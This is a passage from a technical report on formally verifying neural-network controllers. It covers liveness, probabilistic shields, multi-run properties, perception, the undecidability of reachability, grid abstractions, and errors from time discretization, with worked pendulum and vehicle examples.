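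The simplest solution is a deadline. "The car arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property whose unsafe set contains every state in which a timer exceeds 600 seconds and the car has not arrived. Somebody has to choose the deadline, however. If it is too short, a controller that waits for a pedestrian fails the specification, and if it is too long, the specification permits pointless waiting.

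A ranking function can prove that a system eventually reaches a goal without setting a deadline. It assigns each state a rank that falls at every step until the system reaches the goal. The ranks must come from a set in which they cannot keep falling forever, such as the non-negative integers. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train a single network to represent both a ranking function and an inductive invariant for a hardware design. One of their examples is a counter that starts at 0 and should stay below 60 until it reaches 60. The rank is 61 at the start and 1 when the counter reaches 60. The invariant is necessary because the model also contains cycles that would violate the requirement but that the counter never reaches. The invariant excludes these cycles, so the rank doesn't have to fall on them.

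Digital hardware has finitely many states, so a value stored on it cannot decrease forever. A car's distance from its destination is a real number, and it can. If the car covers half the remaining distance at every step, the distance falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and never reaches zero. A proof that the car arrives therefore needs a ranking function that decreases by at least some fixed amount at every step. The decrease must also hold under every disturbance the specification allows. If the specification allows a headwind that can stop the car indefinitely, no ranking function exists, and the engineer has to add an assumption that the wind eventually drops.

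Platzer's logic has a second operator, ⟨α⟩φ, which means that at least one run of α ends in a state where φ holds. He describes this as liveness, but it does not guarantee that the car will arrive. If α includes the wind, the only successful run may be one in which the wind helps. Differential game logic, an extension he also covers, separates the controller's choices from its opponent's and can state that the controller has a winning strategy.

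Progress is also hard to enforce at runtime. A shield is a component that replaces a controller's action when the specification does not show the action to be safe. For an unsafe set, the shield can intervene whenever the next state would leave an inductive invariant. A liveness property gives no such point for intervention, because one more step of delay never violates it. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set how strongly the shield intervenes. Its learned controllers choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and the shield shifts these probabilities towards actions that make progress. With a weak shift, a robot's reward stays close to what it would earn without a shield. An operator can strengthen the shift when the robot's battery is low and it needs to reach a charging station. The shield requires a finite model with a known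 transition graph, and it still provides no deadline for progress.

### Probability

A requirement such as "less than one crash in a billion hours" constrains a probability distribution over trajectories, so it can't be expressed as a set of states or as a property of single trajectories. A transition relation specifies which steps can happen but not how often, so a gust that would push a car off the road makes the car unsafe even if the gust has a one-in-a-trillion probability.

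An engineer can try to meet such a requirement by setting the bound on the disturbance. If a proof rules out crashes while the disturbance stays within its bound, every crash requires at least one violation of the bound. A billion hours at ten steps per second contain 3.6 × 10¹³ steps, so the probability of a violation must be below one in 3.6 × 10¹³ per step. For a normal distribution, this puts the cut-off about 7.6 standard deviations from the mean, where the earlier objections to a cut-off at five apply even more strongly.

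The more direct extension is a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each possible successor of a state and action. The requirement then becomes "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most λ". In a finite model, an ordinary shield can guarantee safety without ever interfering with a controller that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both when the requirement is a probability threshold.

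The proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends a vehicle to a left or a right junction, each offering a harmless action and one that certainly causes a crash. The specification allows a crash probability of 0.5. A controller that takes the dangerous action at only one junction satisfies it, but a controller that takes it at both always crashes. When the controller chooses the dangerous action at the left junction, the shield cannot determine what would have happened at the right. If the shield permits the action at both junctions, it permits the controller that always crashes, and if it blocks the action at either, it interferes with a controller that meets the specification.

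Earlier probabilistic shields evaluated each action separately and blocked those that raised the risk by too large a factor. Heck and colleagues show that a controller can follow this rule at every step and still exceed the overall risk threshold, because the permitted risks add up. Whether an action is acceptable therefore depends on the risks the controller has already taken. They also build shields that guarantee the threshold is not exceeded and gradually permit more behaviour, but this can require large collections of recorded histories.

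The accumulated risk can become a state variable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the shield a budget, which is the probability of violation that the specification still allows. At each step, the controller chooses an action and divides the budget among the possible next states. If the budget is 0.1 and two states are equally likely, the controller may assign 0.2 to one and 0 to the other, since the average is still 0.1. In the junction example, it would assign the whole budget to one side before the coin toss. The shield can then admit the two controllers that take one risk each and block the one that takes both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which concerns shields whose controllers don't commit in advance to how the budget is divided.

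The method also does not require knowing the exact probabilities. It uses samples to construct a set of possible probabilities for each transition, and the shield is designed for the worst case in that set. If each of the two states above is known only to have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, assigning 0.2 to one of them could use 0.12, which exceeds the budget. The controller may therefore assign at most 0.167. More data narrow the range and make the shield less restrictive.

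The resulting guarantee is that, with high confidence based on the samples, the probability of violating the specification is below the threshold. The construction also requires a finite abstraction of the state space, which an engineer must justify separately for a plant with real-valued states. Collecting enough samples is a serious obstacle when crashes are very rare. Without a model that breaks a crash down into more common events, supporting a rate of at most one crash per billion hours at 95 per cent confidence requires about three billion crash-free hours.

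### Comparing runs

Engineers often want similar starts to lead to similar outcomes. An unsafe set cannot express this, even with extra memory, because no single trajectory can violate this requirement. For example, two 1.3 kg rods under the linear controller start at rest, one leaning half a degree to the left and the other half a degree to the right. As before, the controller is too weak for this mass, so the rods slowly settle at about 33° on opposite sides. Both rods are safe under the 90° limit, but the angle between them has grown from 1° to about 66°.

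The limitation applies to every property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, including liveness properties. A system whose only trajectory is the left-hand rod's satisfies "similar starts stay similar" because there is no second trajectory to compare, and so does a system whose only trajectory is the right-hand rod's. If the requirement were a set of permitted trajectories, both trajectories would have to belong to it, and a system containing both would also satisfy the requirement, but that system violates it.

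Requirements that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. One example is the requirement that two runs of the pendulum that start close together stay close together. The standard way to check it is to combine two copies of the closed loop into one system. Each state is then a pair of pendulum states, the initial set contains pairs that are close together, and the unsafe set contains pairs that are too far apart. The engineer must also decide whether both copies experience the same disturbance, such as wind. With the same disturbance, the requirement covers only the effect of different starting states. Allowing the disturbances to differ makes it harder to satisfy.

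Pairing two copies of the system doubles the number of dimensions and requires analysing two copies of the network. The car in the cross-wind would need eight state variables instead of four, or seven if both copies share the same wind. With eight, the earlier grid of a trillion states would grow to 10²⁴. Platzer mentions an extension of differential dynamic logic that supports hyperproperties, including information-flow requirements for hybrid systems.

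Stability is a related requirement that needs only one copy, because it compares each trajectory with a fixed point, such as a rod standing upright and still. Platzer writes it as a formula with nested conditions: for every distance ε there must be a distance δ such that all trajectories starting within δ of the fixed point stay within ε of it. Each choice of ε and δ gives an ordinary safety specification, but stability amounts to infinitely many of them, because ε can be arbitrarily small. The heavy rod is not stable when upright, because even the smallest lean eventually grows to 33°.

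### Perception

In Zhu and colleagues' definition, the controller computes its action from the state, a = π(s). A network that steers by camera computes its action from an image, which depends on the car's position and direction but also on sunlight, rain, worn lane markings and whatever else is in view. A specification that omits the camera therefore does not describe the controller in the car.

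One option is to add a model of the camera, a function g that returns the image for a given state s and surroundings e, where e includes the lighting, the weather and everything else that affects the image. The closed loop then uses π(g(s, e)). This fits the definition of a transition system, but g must be accurate for every e the specification allows. No equation as short as a pendulum's equation of motion describes how a wet road looks at dusk. A proof that uses a simplified g covers only the images that g can produce.

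The alternative is to leave out the images and bound the error in what the system extracts from them. The cross-wind specification does this with its position sensor. For a maximum sensor error of e, the network's allowance in that proof is 2 − 3e, which gave the earlier figure of 1.25 at e = 0.25. If a camera-based estimate could be off by 0.5, the allowance would fall to 0.5, and at an error of 2/3 it would be zero. The proof would then fail for every network, though a different proof might still succeed.

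The bound also has to hold. A camera-based estimator may be accurate to a few centimetres on most frames and then mistake a crack in the road for a lane marking. A bound large enough to cover that mistake may leave no allowance, while a smaller one excludes the case people worry about. Sensor failures on real vehicles raise the same problem.

Even a perfectly accurate sensor may not reveal the whole state. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) consider a robot on a grid that can detect whether its cell is ordinary, a dead zone or the target, but not which ordinary cell it is in. When it moves, it may slide two cells instead of one. Their shield tracks every cell the robot could be in. After each action, it computes all possible next cells and discards those that don't match the new observation. It permits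 an action only if the robot would have a safe way to continue from every cell the action could lead to.

Suppose the robot's sensors can't tell whether it is in cell 1 or cell 4 of a corridor, and cell 5 is a dead zone. Moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2 or 3, which may be harmless. Moving right from cell 4 may lead to cell 5. The shield must block the move even if the robot is actually in cell 1, so poor sensing makes a safe controller more cautious.

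This method requires only the set of possible transitions, not their exact probabilities. But it may have to consider many sets of possible positions. A grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ non-empty ones, and the worst-case computing time for such shields grows exponentially. Carr and colleagues reduce the computation by dividing the grid into smaller regions, computing a shield for each and passing the set of possible positions between them. They report that this works in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle. The grid is still finite, however, and there are only three possible observations, far fewer than a camera can produce.

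### Harms outside the unsafe set

A specification can also omit a harm because nobody thought of it, and a controller can then cause that harm even though the proof that it meets the specification is correct. An insulin pump whose unsafe set contains only dangerously low blood sugar counts as safe if it never delivers any insulin. A collision-avoidance system whose unsafe set concerns only other aircraft may turn away from an aircraft and towards a mountain.

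Some omissions are easy to repair once somebody notices them. If the insulin model already includes blood sugar, the engineer can add dangerously high values to the unsafe set and look for a new proof. Other omissions require changing the model itself. The cross-wind model has no variable for a cyclist, so its unsafe set cannot include a collision with one until the engineer adds the cyclist's position to the state and decides how cyclists may move.

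Formal definitions of safety don't determine which outcomes are harmful. Alpern and Schneider's definition puts only one restriction on the "bad thing", which is that it must occur at an identifiable point. Any set of states can serve as the unsafe set, including the empty set, in which case every controller counts as safe. Temporal logic, probabilities and pairs of runs let an engineer express more kinds of harm, but someone still has to specify which harms to rule out.

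An engineer can guard against unforeseen states by listing the states that people have examined and found acceptable, and marking all others as unsafe. For the pendulum, this might mean permitting only the angles and speeds at which somebody has tested the rod. Such a specification also forbids many harmless states, so fewer controllers can satisfy it. The protection extends only to the variables in the model. If the model omits the motor's temperature, a controller that overheats the motor while holding the rod upright still satisfies the specification.

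## What can be decided about a specification

An engineer can ask two yes-or-no questions about a specification: whether a given controller satisfies it, and whether any controller could. A question of this kind is decidable if some program answers it correctly in every case. For learned controllers, the first question is undecidable in general, even when the plant does almost nothing.

### A network that runs a program

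In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this for ReLU networks, a common type in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They ask whether a closed loop can reach a given set of target states after some number of steps. If the target states are the unsafe ones, the loop is safe exactly when it cannot reach them.

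Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (0 stays at 0), or jump to another instruction if a counter is 0. The last instruction stops the machine. No program can decide for every two-counter machine whether it ever stops, a result that Schilling and Zimmermann take from a 1967 book by Marvin Minsky.

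The current line p and the two counters c and d describe the machine at any moment. Schilling and Zimmermann use these three numbers as the plant's state. The network reads them and outputs the values they will have after one more instruction, and the plant copies the output into the state.

Suppose line 4 reads "if c is 0, jump to line 9". The network first needs a switch s that is 1 on line 4 and 0 on every other line. Because p is a whole number, this works:

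- h = max(0, p − 3)
- s = max(0, h − 2·max(0, h − 1))

A second value, z = max(0, s − c), is 1 only if the machine is on line 4 and c is 0. The new line is then p + s + 4z.

| Current state | s | z | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| line 4, c = 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| line 4, c = 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| line 6, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 (unchanged) |

Adding 1 to c is easier, since the new values are c + s and p + s. The network has one such part for each line except the last, and these parts run in parallel. At each step, one part carries out its instruction and the others return p, c and d unchanged. The sum of their outputs is therefore the new values plus one copy of the old values for each idle part, and the output layer subtracts these copies. On the last line every switch is 0, so the state never changes again.

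Let (0, 0, 0) be the only initial state, and let the unsafe states be those in which p is the last line. The loop is unsafe exactly when the machine stops. A program that could decide safety for all such loops could also decide whether each two-counter machine stops, which no program can do.

The network has three inputs, three outputs, whole-number weights and six hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Longer programs need wider layers, but the number of layers stays the same. Schilling and Zimmermann also construct a version with a single hidden layer, which takes seven steps to carry out each instruction and needs more inputs and outputs for longer programs.

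There is only one initial state and no disturbance, and each step is easy to compute. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of steps.

### Older results and the theorem's limits

Several earlier undecidability results concerned the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1998 paper by Henzinger and others on linear hybrid automata, whose variables change at constant rates within each mode. These are simpler than the thermostat, whose cooling rate depends on the temperature. They also cite work by Koiran and Moore showing that a sufficiently complex plant makes reachability undecidable even without a controller. The new theorem shows that verification is undecidable for ReLU networks even when the plant only copies its input, which is about as simple as a plant can be.

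Running a counter machine on a network is also an older idea. Hyötyniemi did it in 1996 with recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves, and a network connected to a copying plant does much the same. Schilling and Zimmermann describe their own construction as mainly of pedagogical value. Schilling and other co-authors had already proved a similar result for decision-tree controllers, so replacing the network with a decision tree, which is easier to read, does not remove the problem.

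The theorem rules out a program that decides safety for every loop. Engineers can still prove that particular loops are safe, and the proof for the car in the cross-wind takes only a few lines. But the theorem implies that some safe loops have no proof that a computer could find by searching. When there is one initial state, a computer can detect an unsafe loop by running it until it reaches an unsafe state. If every safe loop had a proof in some fixed formal language, the computer could search for that proof at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. Safety would then be decidable, which contradicts the theorem.

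Every safe loop has an inductive invariant, because its set of reachable states is one. For some safe loops, however, no inductive invariant can be described in a way that lets a computer check the three conditions. A verification tool for this class of loops must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, stop without an answer or run forever. If it stops without an answer, the loop may still be safe.

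### A fixed number of steps

A question is semi-decidable if a program can always confirm a "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Reachability from a single initial state is semi-decidable when each step is computable, because the program can simulate the loop. Simulation does not work for a region of initial states, because it would require infinitely many runs.

Schilling and Zimmermann solve this problem for a class of plants they call ω-regular. They write each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. A plant belongs to the class if a finite automaton can read the digits of its input and output side by side and accept exactly the correct pairs. An automaton can check an addition, for example, by tracking only the carry from one column to the next. Sälzer and colleagues had already shown that every ReLU network with rational weights has such an automaton.

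Combining the network's automaton with the plant's gives an automaton for one step of the loop, and combining k copies of that gives an automaton for k steps. A program can decide whether this automaton accepts some pair of an initial state and an unsafe state, so safety for a fixed number of steps is decidable. Trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually finds a violation if one exists. The class includes plants that switch between several linear maps, which can describe adaptive cruise control. The pendulum is not in the class because its equation contains sin η.

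Decidable questions can still take a lot of computation to answer. Each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs 0. Over ten steps, a network with 20 such neurons has 200 of these two-way branches, which allow up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Good tools don't examine most of them, but the problem is NP-complete even for a single pass through the network, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

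### Whether any controller could succeed

If a specification is unrealizable, no amount of training will produce a controller that satisfies it. The pendulum with a delayed motor was an example under its stricter limits. Contradictions between several rules can be harder to notice. Rodríguez and colleagues give an example in temporal logic modulo theories in which, at each step, the environment chooses x and then the controller chooses y:

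- if x is below 2, the next y must be above 1;
- if x is at least 2, the current y must be below x.

Each rule is easy to satisfy alone. But if x and y are integers, the environment can win by playing 1 and then 2, because the first move requires the next y to be at least 2 and the second requires that same y to be at most 1.

If y can be any real number, the controller can set y to 1.5 at every step, because 1.5 is above 1 and below every x that is at least 2. Whether a specification is realizable can therefore depend on how finely the controller can set its action. An insulin pump that delivers only whole units might be unable to satisfy a specification that a pump with half units could satisfy.

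Rodríguez and colleagues search for such winning plays automatically. They fix a number of steps k, write out a copy of the rules for each step, and use a solver to check whether some sequence of environment moves breaks the rules whatever the controller does. They treat any obligation that falls after the last step as fulfilled, so every violation the solver finds is real. With k = 1 it finds none, because playing 1 restricts only the next y, and the controller can still answer 2 with 1. With k = 2, it finds the play 1, 2.

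This play wins regardless of how the controller responds, but sometimes the environment has to react. Another of their specifications, also over the integers, includes these rules:

- if x is from 5 to 9 and y is negative, the next y must be above 9;
- if x is from 5 to 9 and y is not negative, the next y must be at most 9;
- if x is from 10 to 15, y must be below x;
- if x is above 15, y must be above x.

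The environment plays 7 and waits for the controller's answer, y. If y is negative, the environment plays 10, and the next y must be above 9 and below 10. Otherwise it plays 18, and the next y must be at most 9 and above 18. Under these four rules alone, no fixed sequence of moves wins.

The solver can work directly with numbers, but translating the rules into true-or-false variables first is usually faster. In the original example, all that matters is whether x is below, equal to or above 2, whether y is above 1, and whether y is below x. For each case of x, the translation lists the combinations of truth values that the controller can give the two conditions on y. When x is 2, no integer y satisfies both conditions, but a real y can. The result of the translation is a game with a finite set of moves.

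In tests on 16 specifications, translation took at most 8 seconds per specification, and the search for fixed sequences of 100 steps then took less than 14 seconds. A hundred steps is a realistic length, because a specification with deadlines of 0.2 and 20 seconds already needs that many. Searching for strategies that react to the controller took between about 6 and 89 minutes for 10 steps, and at 20 steps it produced no result for half of the specifications.

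### What a witness proves

A winning play for the environment proves that the specification is unrealizable. If a search over fixed sequences finds none, the environment may still have a strategy that reacts to the controller. If a search that also covers reactive strategies finds none, the environment cannot force a violation within k steps, but it may be able to force one later. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that every unrealizable safety specification in their setting has a witness of some finite length, though the length is not known in advance.

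This result depends on the limits of their logic. Suppose a controller must first set a countdown to any whole number, which then falls by 1 at each step, and 0 is unsafe. No controller can satisfy this specification. But for any k, the controller can choose a number larger than k and survive k steps, so no search of fixed length can show that the specification is unsatisfiable. The example needs a number that carries over from one step to the next. Rodríguez and colleagues leave to future work logics that carry richer data over time. Plants usually depend on such data, since the next position is computed from the current one.

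Witnesses also help engineers repair a specification. Rodríguez and colleagues consider a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. In one witness, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In their simulator, the wind can move the drone by up to 0.6 per step along each axis, while the drone's own action can move it by at most 0.5. A steady wind at full strength therefore carries the drone downwind even if the drone resists as hard as it can. In another witness, the drone recovers from one gust and then a stronger one pushes it the opposite way. Engineers could respond to the first witness by lowering the specification's limit on wind strength, and to the second by limiting how quickly the wind can change direction. Either change makes the specification easier to satisfy but adds an assumption about the weather that somebody has to justify.

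### Grouping states into cells

Both questions are decidable for finite systems, so many tools divide the state space into finitely many cells. A cell for the pendulum might contain all states with an angle between 10° and 20° and a speed between 10° and 20° per second. The cells form a graph, with an arrow from one cell to another if a state in the first might step into the second. For each cell, a tool computes a region guaranteed to contain every successor of the cell's states, and draws an arrow to each cell that this region touches.

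Peper and colleagues call such an abstraction conservative if the cells cover all states and the arrows cover all possible steps. Every real trajectory then follows a path in the graph. The closed loop is safe if no path leads from a cell containing an initial state to a cell containing an unsafe state.

The reverse does not hold, because the graph does not record where in a cell the trajectory is. The 1 kg pendulum with its linear controller and the 30° limit is a counterexample when the cells span 10° and 10° per second. The worst initial state, at 20° and 20° per second, steps to 22.0° and 3.4° per second, which is in the cell from 20° to 30° and from 0° to 10° per second. That cell also contains the state at 29.5° and 9° per second, which steps to 30.4°. The graph therefore contains a path that breaks the limit, although the rod never leans further than 22.3°.

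The tool can remove a spurious path like this by making the relevant cells smaller. If it splits the second cell at 25°, the first step always lands in the lower half, and from there the next step reaches at most 26°. In the automated method that Peper and colleagues describe, the tool follows the real states along the suspicious path. If none of them can complete it, the tool splits a cell and checks the graph again. The undecidability theorem implies that, for some safe loops, no amount of splitting will produce a proof.

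The number of cells also limits the method, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the earlier grid of points did for the car in the cross-wind. Halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the pendulum and by 16 for the car.

Even a large grid can leave much unproved. Peper and colleagues tested a simple vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the area. They divided each of its three state variables into 60 intervals, giving 216,000 cells. When they used boxes to enclose the successors, they could verify 21.7 per cent of the starting cells from which a finer analysis found that the vehicle succeeds. Closer-fitting shapes raised this to 22.0 per cent but increased the time needed to build the graph from 9 to 162 seconds. One problem was arrows from a cell back to itself, which allow a path to stay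 there forever. When they deleted such arrows after proving that the vehicle must leave the cell, the share verified with the closer-fitting shapes rose to 40.1 per cent.

### Finding a controller on the grid

A finite graph can also help show that a specification is realizable. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds shields this way. The tool starts with all cells that contain only safe states, and repeatedly removes any cell in which every available action might lead outside the remaining set. This ends because there are finitely many cells. In each remaining cell, the shield then permits the actions that cannot lead outside the set.

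If the graph is conservative and the remaining cells cover the initial set, the specification is realizable. If they do not cover it, the grid may be too coarse. In one of the tool's examples, a player must keep a bouncing ball in the air by hitting it, and on a coarse grid the tool may be unable to show that any action is safe. The successful grid had 1,430,000 cells. Neighbouring cells often permitted the same actions, so a second algorithm could merge them into 2,972 regions.

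A controller found on a conservative graph also works on the real-valued plant, because the arrows from a cell cover the successors of every state in it. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, calculate how much additional disturbance such a controller can tolerate. For a safety requirement, they measure how far the successors of each cell stay from the edge of the set they must not leave. If the distance is 0.3, an additional disturbance of less than 0.3 cannot carry the plant outside. They prove that their margins are larger than those of an earlier method, which required the original graph to remain a valid abstraction of the disturbed plant.

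A grid also covers only a bounded range of states, and the ball could move too fast or too high for it. Brorholt and colleagues let the user decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. The shield permits more if leaving counts as safe, but the user is then assuming that nothing bad happens outside the grid. Ait Si and colleagues avoid this assumption by allowing a state outside the grid to lead to any cell.

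### Estimating the arrows by simulation

Computing every possible successor is difficult for plants with complicated dynamics, so Brorholt and colleagues estimate the arrows. For the bouncing ball, their tool simulates nine points in each cell and draws an arrow to every cell in which a simulation ends. If the simulator is accurate, these arrows are all real, but others may be missing, and a missing arrow can hide a path to a crash. A conservative abstraction, by contrast, includes every real arrow but may add extra ones, which can make a safe system look unsafe.

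The tool's shield is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if the simulations found every relevant transition. Brorholt and colleagues tested a controller trained under the ball's shield in 10,000 runs of 120 seconds and saw no failures. At 99 per cent confidence, the probability of failure is at most 0.053 per cent per run, which is useful evidence but doesn't rule out failure.

Peper and colleagues also offer a sampling method, with a bound on how much it may have missed. The bound depends on the number of samples and on how many arrows have appeared exactly once, because if there are many such arrows, others probably remain undiscovered. For the vehicle, they drew about 19.3 million states at random and concluded, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that a new random state would have less than a 1 per cent chance of revealing a missing arrow.

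On a grid of 216,000 cells, however, 1 per cent of the state space is 2,160 cells. The bound also applies to states drawn uniformly from the whole space, whereas a controller may keep returning to a small part of it. If the missing arrows are concentrated there, the vehicle could encounter them far more than 1 per cent of the time.

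## Time steps, approximations and rounding

A safety proof applies to the transition relation the engineer wrote. If the plant is modeled by a differential equation, that relation is usually an approximation of the equation. The proof also usually assumes exact numbers, while the chip that runs the controller rounds them. The system described by the equation can therefore be unsafe even when the proof is correct, and the equation itself may not describe the physical plant accurately.

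### A correct proof with a false conclusion

The following example is original to this report. A plant has one state variable x, which changes at the rate x + a, where a is the controller's action. Without a controller, x moves away from 0. The controller reads x once a second, sets a = −2.5x and holds that action until the next reading. The initial states have |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe states have |x| > 5.

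The rate at each reading is x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so an Euler step gives x − 1.5x = −0.5x as the next x. Every step halves the distance from 0, so |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant and the written system is safe.

In the differential equation, the rate changes during the second, because x moves while a stays the same. For a step of T seconds with a constant action, the exact solution is

next x = eᵀ·x + (eᵀ − 1)·a.

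With T = 1 and a = −2.5x, this comes to about −1.58x. Starting from 1, the controller reads −1.58, 2.49, −3.93 and then 6.19, which is unsafe. The values grow because x crosses 0 about half a second after each reading, but the controller keeps pushing in the same direction until the next one. After the crossing, the plant's own dynamics also push x in that direction, away from 0.

With a step of 0.1 seconds, the Euler factor is 0.85 and the exact factor is about 0.84, so the proof's conclusion is true. The Euler relation shrinks x for any step shorter than 1.33 seconds, but the exact solution shrinks it only for steps shorter than about 0.85 seconds. For steps between those two lengths, the proof still succeeds but its conclusion is false.

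The engineer can improve the model without changing the controller, by dividing each second into several Euler steps that all use the same action.

| Model of one second | Factor applied to x |
|---|---|
| 1 Euler step | −0.5 |
| 2 Euler steps | −0.875 |
| 3 Euler steps | −1.06 |
| 10 Euler steps | −1.39 |
| exact solution | −1.58 |

An engineer who halved the model's step as a check would still find the controller safe. The growth only appears with three steps.

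Zhu and colleagues note that Euler's method can be a poor approximation when the dynamics are highly nonlinear, and point to more precise methods such as Runge–Kutta. It can also be a poor approximation for linear dynamics, as with the plant above. For their pendulum with a 0.1-second step, the error is modest. In the first step of the earlier hand calculation, Euler's method gave 22.0° and 3.4° per second, while an accurate solution gives 21.2° and 4.1° per second.

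### When a shorter step does not help

Shortening the controller's own step usually brings the Euler model closer to the truth, but not if the controller pushes harder as the step gets shorter. Nešić and Loría, in *On uniform asymptotic stability of time-varying parameterized discrete-time cascades*, give an example with a position and a speed, where the action is the acceleration:

action = −(position + 2 × speed)/T.

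In the Euler model, position and velocity both decay to zero when T is small. Under the exact motion, an object that starts at position 0 with velocity 1 receives the action −2/T, so after T seconds it is back at position 0 with velocity −1. The next step reverses the velocity again, and the object oscillates forever, however small T is. A disturbance that alternated in sync with the oscillation could increase the speed at every step.

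As the time step T shrinks, the error of one Euler step normally shrinks in proportion to T². Here the action grows in proportion to 1/T, so the error shrinks only in proportion to T, no faster than the controller's progress per step.

Nešić and Loría prove that a controller designed on an approximate model makes the exact closed loop settle within any chosen distance of its target if the sampling period T is short enough and two conditions hold. The approximate loop must converge at a rate that does not deteriorate as T shrinks, and the one-step error of the closed loop must shrink faster than T. The theorem guarantees that a suitable T exists but does not give its value, and it does not cover unsafe sets. They also warn that the required sampling may be too fast for the available hardware.

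### Exact solutions and error bounds

For a linear plant, the engineer can replace the Euler step with the exact solution, as in the first example. This removes the error at the readings. The controller can still be any neural network, because its action is constant during the step. For most nonlinear plants, the equation has no known closed-form solution.

The engineer can instead keep the Euler step and add a disturbance large enough to cover its error. In the first example, when |x| ≤ 1, the Euler step and the exact solution differ by at most 1.08 for a one-second step. The next x can then be as large as 0.5 + 1.08 = 1.58, so |x| ≤ 1 is no longer an invariant and the false proof fails. For a step of 0.1 seconds, the difference is at most 0.008. The next x is then at most 0.858, and the proof holds for the differential equation at every reading.

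When there is no exact solution to compare with, the error of one step is still known to be at most T²/2 times the largest second derivative of the state during that step. To use this bound, the engineer needs to know which region the state stays in between readings. Modeling the error as a disturbance of this size makes the specification stricter than necessary and leaves the controller less margin for wind, because a disturbance may push in whichever direction is worst, while the real error is a fixed function of the state.

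### Between the readings

A transition system with exact steps can still miss a collision. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, the step is half a second, and an obstacle occupies the space from 2 to 3 metres ahead. The vehicle's position is 0 in one state and 5 metres in the next. Neither state is unsafe, although the vehicle is inside the obstacle from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

Discrete-time safety theorems do not exclude this. For example, the theorem in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) covers the states at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on.

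The simplest remedy is to enlarge the unsafe set. At 10 metres per second, every point on the vehicle's path is within 2.5 metres of a point where a reading is taken, so adding 2.5 metres on each side of the obstacle catches every collision. But this also makes the vehicle's starting position, 2 metres from the obstacle, unsafe even for a stationary vehicle. Making the extra distance depend on speed reduces this problem.

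A controller can also keep a margin that depends on how sharply its path may bend. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, use a function B that is at least 0 throughout a region they have proved safe. A safety filter checks at each reading how fast B may fall, and changes the action if necessary. Let η be a bound on how strongly B can curve downwards before the next reading. The filter requires

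rate of change of B ≥ −γB + ηT/2,

where γ limits how quickly the vehicle may approach the boundary. After τ seconds, B is then at least (1 − γτ)B + ητ(T − τ)/2, which cannot be negative before the next reading if γT ≤ 1.

This margin leaves the controller fewer actions to choose from, and sometimes none. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, simulated a robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it within 5 seconds. They first tested a standard controller, whose safety guarantee assumes continuous updates, with readings taken every 0.1 seconds. The robot crossed the obstacle's boundary when it initially headed straight for the obstacle or 15° to one side. With a margin for the motion between readings, the robot stayed out of the obstacle, but at some point no action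 satisfied all the constraints. With a version that relaxed the margin's requirements but kept the safety guarantee, the robot reached the target from every heading tested.

Chaubey and colleagues' filter has a similar gap. Its guarantee holds as long as a permitted action exists at each reading, but they do not prove that one always will. Building a margin into the safe region would help but would shrink the region. Their simulated vehicles and drones all stayed safe with readings every 0.05 seconds. These runs are evidence about the filter, but the theorem is not known to apply to them because they estimated η numerically without certifying it.

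### Enclosing the whole interval

A verification tool can compute a set that contains the state at every moment between two readings, which removes the need to guess a margin. For the vehicle, this set runs from 0 to 5 metres and overlaps the obstacle, so the tool detects the collision.

For a differential equation, the tool guesses a range for x over the time step and then checks it. In the first example, with x = 1, a = −2.5 and a step of 0.1 seconds, the guess might be that x stays between 0.8 and 1.1. The rate x − 2.5 would then lie between −1.7 and −1.4, so x could fall by at most 0.17 and could not rise. This keeps x between 0.83 and 1, which is inside the guessed range. The guess is therefore correct, because x could leave the range only by changing faster than the rates inside it allow. If the result did not fit, the tool would try a larger range.

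*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses a more precise version of this check. It describes the motion by a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. It treats the network's action as constant between readings, then bounds the network's next output and repeats. Every enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess can accumulate over many steps. The guarantee covers a finite time, and extending it indefinitely requires another argument, such as Kresse and colleagues' test of whether the newest set lies inside an earlier one.

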